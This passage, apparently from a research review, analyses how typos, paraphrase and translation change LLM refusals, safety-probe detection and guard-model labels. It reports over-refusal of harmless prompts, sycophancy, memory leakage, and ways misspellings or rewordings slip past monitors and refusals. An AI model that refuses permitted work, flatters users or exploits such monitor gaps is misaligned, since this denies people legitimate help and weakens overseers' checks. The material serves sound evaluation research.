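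The same light typos harmed a safety monitor more. David and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states to flag malicious prompts, and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without typos and 85.4% with them. The probe read only the last token of the user's message, and several of the typos were near the end. A typo changes the hidden state most at its own position, and the effect mostly fades within about ten tokens. When the researchers added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message and trained a probe to read the end of that passage, it caught 98.7% of the misspelled malicious prompts. Training the original probe on misspelled text raised its detection rate only to 93.8%.

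These tests used prompts from the same 29 datasets as the training. On datasets left out of training, the original probe caught about 39% of malicious prompts even in clean text, and the added passage raised this to 47%. Typos are therefore a smaller problem for this monitor than unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 7B was more likely to side with the user in languages with little training data than in widely used ones. The gap was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. These similar gaps suggest a general decline rather than a weakness specific to safety, but how often a model sides with the user doesn't measure its competence or how often it refuses requests.

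### A paired test

A better test would start with pairs of requests that share most of their wording and subject matter but differ in whether they are harmful. One request might ask for a message that tricks people into giving away a password, and the other for a message that warns people about such tricks. Neuwinger and colleagues built matched sets of this kind in 60 languages. The tester would apply the same edits to both requests, then measure how much competence the model retains, how many refusals it retains, and how often it refuses the harmful requests whose meaning it can correctly restate.

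Here is an invented example with 200 pairs:

| Result (invented figures) | Original wording | Altered wording | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered correctly | 200 of 200 | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Harmful requests refused | 196 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 82% |

The model lost 10 correct answers but 36 refusals, a larger gap than chance would normally produce with 200 pairs. If it misread harmful requests about as often as harmless ones, misreading would explain only about 10 of the 36 lost refusals.

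The third figure, the refusal rate among altered harmful requests that the model restates correctly, directly tests whether lost refusals come from misreading. Suppose the model, when asked separately what each request means, restates 190 correctly and had refused 155 of those (82%). It failed to refuse 35 requests that it could understand, so better comprehension would help little. If it had instead restated only 162 correctly and refused 158 of those (98%), most of the lost refusals would come from misreading.

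Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) made a similar check in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They translated different parts of 190 harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish, leaving the rest in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate differed by 5.3 points depending on which part was translated. They also asked the model to state the content of each prompt, which it did correctly for 70.4% of them. Among requests it restated correctly in both versions, refusal rates still differed by 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. Misreading therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

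Zhou and colleagues point out that the correctly restated requests are a biased sample, because the translation affects which requests a model can restate. The ones it restates correctly may be simpler or more explicit, and so easier to refuse. A model might also refuse to restate a harmful request that it understands, and a tester who counts this as a failure of comprehension will underestimate what the model understood.

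Measuring a model's internal states can help separate the two causes. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that in languages where models refused less, harmful and harmless prompts often remained distinguishable in their internal states. The paper recommends checking whether a model represents the harm before deciding how to repair its refusals.

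### Counting errors in both directions

A model that refused every request would still refuse every harmful one after an edit, so the test also has to count refusals of harmless requests. Suppose an edit lowers refusals of harmful requests from 196 to 160 and refusals of harmless ones from 40 to 4. Both fall by 36, so the model has become more willing to answer both kinds of request by the same amount. If refusals of harmless requests had stayed at 40, the model would have become worse at telling the two kinds apart.

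*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark in African languages, found that models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts. Its researchers suggest that the models react to words that look unsafe instead of the intent of the sentence. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training in English and five other languages. In most cases the training reduced usefulness more in the other languages than in English, and in many of those cases it also gave less protection. A test that recorded only refusals of harmful requests would have missed the greater loss of usefulness.

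A tester shouldn't count every harmless answer to a harmful request as a refusal, either. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four small models. Only 40% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer. A model can therefore look safer in a language because it is less competent in that language. Likewise, the invented model may have given fewer than 40 harmful answers to the 40 altered requests it didn't refuse.

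Refusals are somewhat easier to score than harmful answers. When Zhou and colleagues had people check 185 responses, their main judge model's labels matched the human ones in 182 cases for refusal and 178 for harmful content.

### Consistency across paraphrases

An average refusal rate can hide lapses on individual requests. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of reworded harmful prompts, yet they failed to refuse at least one rewording of about a third of the original prompts. If each rewording had an independent 6% chance of not being refused, six or seven rewordings per prompt would produce this result.

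Refusals of harmless requests can be inconsistent too. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, collected 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and generated five paraphrases of each. After filtering, about 10,000 prompts remained. For each prompt that a model refused, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that it had answered, then scored how differently the model processed them:

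confusion score = 0.4 × difference in token vectors + 0.1 × difference in token probabilities + 0.5 × difference in perplexity

They average this score over the five neighbours and report three measures. The *confusion index* is the mean score over all refused prompts, the *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75, and the *confusion depth* is the standard deviation of the scores.

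| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused equally often, but Mistral's confusion rate was about a hundred times as high. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen's refusals are much more consistent. That ratio exaggerates the difference between the models because it depends on the cut-off of 0.75. Their average scores differ by only 0.067, but Mistral's is just below the cut-off and Qwen's is well below it.

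The score is also a doubtful measure of contradiction. It rises when a model processes a refused prompt differently from the prompts it answered, possibly because the prompts differ in some relevant way. The search for neighbours covers every prompt the model answered, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. A simpler measure would be the share of original requests for which the model refuses some versions and answers others.

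The dataset's filter kept prompts with middling risk scores, and some paraphrases deliberately used softer or harsher keywords, so a few of the differences in refusal may have been reasonable. The researchers also identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which appear in helpful answers too.

They report that Mistral's refusals were most often confused on low-risk prompts. In two of the groups they compared, the confusion rate was 59% for low-risk paraphrases (about 19 of 32 refusals) and 28% for high-risk ones (about 5 of 18). Both percentages are based on few refusals.

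Rewording a prompt can change the size of an effect on refusal without removing it. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models were more likely to refuse requests from criminal legal work when the prompt said the user was a lawyer or worked for a supreme court. When the statement about the lawyer was paraphrased, Llama's refusals differed by only one in 200, while Apertus's rose from 34 to 57. Both models still showed the effect, but testing a single wording would have given a poor estimate of its size for Apertus.

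In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, models refused some wordings more often than others, perhaps partly because the wordings differed in meaning. The wording they never refused was a request for a list of providers, while the ones they often refused were requests for advice or questions about whom to trust.

Newer models may be more stable. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests over-refusal on combinations of images and text, found that GPT-4.1's refusal and answer rates changed by more than 25 points across perturbations. Rates for the Gemini and GPT-5 families changed by less than 5 points on average.

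### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. In one example, a user asks for help with a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Only the deception is harmful, but a model trained to refuse the whole request may also learn to associate "create a video" or "can you help me" with refusal. They call such phrases *refusal triggers*.

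To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose earlier safety training had been removed, using a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers. Before this fine-tuning, the model refused 4% of the harmless remainders. Afterwards it refused 71% of them and 71% of close paraphrases, but only 45% of versions that dropped several details. Refusals therefore carried over to new wording but became less common as the content moved further from the training examples. When the researchers trained the model only on refusals, it refused at least 96% of every version, but a model trained this way may refuse almost anything.

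Their remedy is to add the harmless remainders to the training data, with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general ones:

| Test | Before safety training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user questions refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless requests resembling harmful ones refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
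| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples prevented many false refusals, but the model answered more harmful requests than with the general examples and still refused over half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline model refused 96% of school maths problems. Still, the result fits the explanation. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with less similar ones, refusals of ordinary questions rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, and the model answered fewer harmful requests.

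*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changes the answers in the training data instead of the requests. Leaving stock refusal statements out of the safety examples reduced false refusals, while results on tests of safety and general ability stayed about the same.

### Guard models under paraphrase

Many chatbots also use a guard model to check their answers, and its rating can depend on wording too. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. These models give an answer a safety score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores below 0.5 as unsafe. In their opening example, one refusal, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that", scored 0.98, and another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", scored 0.41.

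Researchers paraphrased a set of model answers and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the label a guard model gave an answer. This happened for less than 1% of the answers the guard model had confidently labelled safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently labelled unsafe, depending on the guard model.

Some of these score changes were probably justified because the paraphrase had changed the meaning. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning. On a benchmark of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough by the researchers' standard, though keeping only its most confident judgments could raise that share. In one case, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence is ordinary security advice,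 so a higher score makes sense.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give every paraphrase of an answer a similar score. The training is self-supervised, meaning that it needs no human labels. For each set of n paraphrases with scores pᵢ, it picks a target score and minimises

loss = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − target|

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.52, so training towards the mean would teach the guard model to label all five safe, even though it had labelled three of them unsafe. The researchers' method instead chooses the target based on how the scores are skewed. If a few are much higher than the rest, as here, it uses the 25th percentile, which is 0.3. If a few are much lower, it uses the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetrical, it uses the 40th.

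Training towards the mean often produced the fewest label changes, but it did this by pushing scores upwards until the guard models called nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell. The skew-based target gave these results:

| Guard model | Label changes, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45% → 25% | 72% → 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 51% → 18% | 69% → 72% |
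| Granite Guardian 8B | 28% → 9% | 81% → 83% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28% → 15% | 80% → 80% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30% → 16% | 48% → 49% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35% → 7% | 48% → 49% |

After training, the smaller ShieldGemma rarely changed its label but was right only about half the time.

The rates of label change are also hard to interpret. Each is an average over three groups of answers (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe), weighted equally whatever their size. The rate within a group can fall without any label becoming more stable. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme but never moves one across 0.5, so it can't change any label. It still cut the rate of label change in ShieldGemma's ambiguous group from 50% to 3%, so answers must have moved between groups. Similar movement may account for part of the improvement after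 training, although it can't explain the gains in accuracy.

The training carried over only partly when the researchers tested styles that were not in the training data, including legal language and pirate talk. Label changes became rarer in all six guard models for confidently unsafe answers. For confidently safe answers, they became rarer in three models but more common in the other three, rising from 19% to 27% in the larger Granite Guardian.

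### What 50 paraphrased items can show

Many robustness checks use far fewer items than the main experiment. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots use stored memories about a user. A chatbot fails if it brings an irrelevant memory into its answer, or if a memory leads it to endorse the user's beliefs when it should be objective. To see whether these failures depended on wording, the researchers paraphrased 50 of the questions for each type of failure.

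Gemini 3 Pro's leakage rate rose from 68% to 76%, a net increase of only four failures, from 34 to 38. Four items could have gone from pass to fail with none going the other way, or ten could have got worse and six better.

Even the first possibility would be weak evidence. If an item that changes is equally likely to get better or worse, four changes will all go in the same direction one time in eight. Among sixteen changes, a split at least as uneven as ten to six would occur about 45% of the time. With ten worse and six better, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 24. The researchers would need about 390 items to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point rise when results change this often.

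Other models' leakage rates fell, by one item for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 endorsed users' beliefs in 52% of cases with each wording, though not necessarily in the same cases. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the failures don't come from particular wordings. High failure rates stayed high, which supports this, but the data can't rule out moderate effects of wording.

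The scoring rule also affects the size of the change. The researchers generated three answers to each question and counted the question as a failure if any answer failed. If the answers failed independently, failure rates of 68% and 76% would correspond to about 32% and 38% per answer, so a user who asked once would see a rise of about 6 points rather than 8.

*PersistBench* also compares competence with safety, but only on requests in their original wording. Across 18 models, failure to use a helpful memory had a correlation of −0.38 with leakage and −0.25 with endorsing the user's beliefs, so models that used memories well tended to misuse them slightly more often. Gemini 3 Pro failed to use helpful memories in only 4% of cases but had a leakage rate of 59.5% on the full benchmark, while GPT-4o had a failure rate of 53% and a leakage rate of 13%. With only 18 models, the true correlation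 with leakage could be anything from strongly negative to weakly positive, but the result gives no reason to expect more competent models to be safer.
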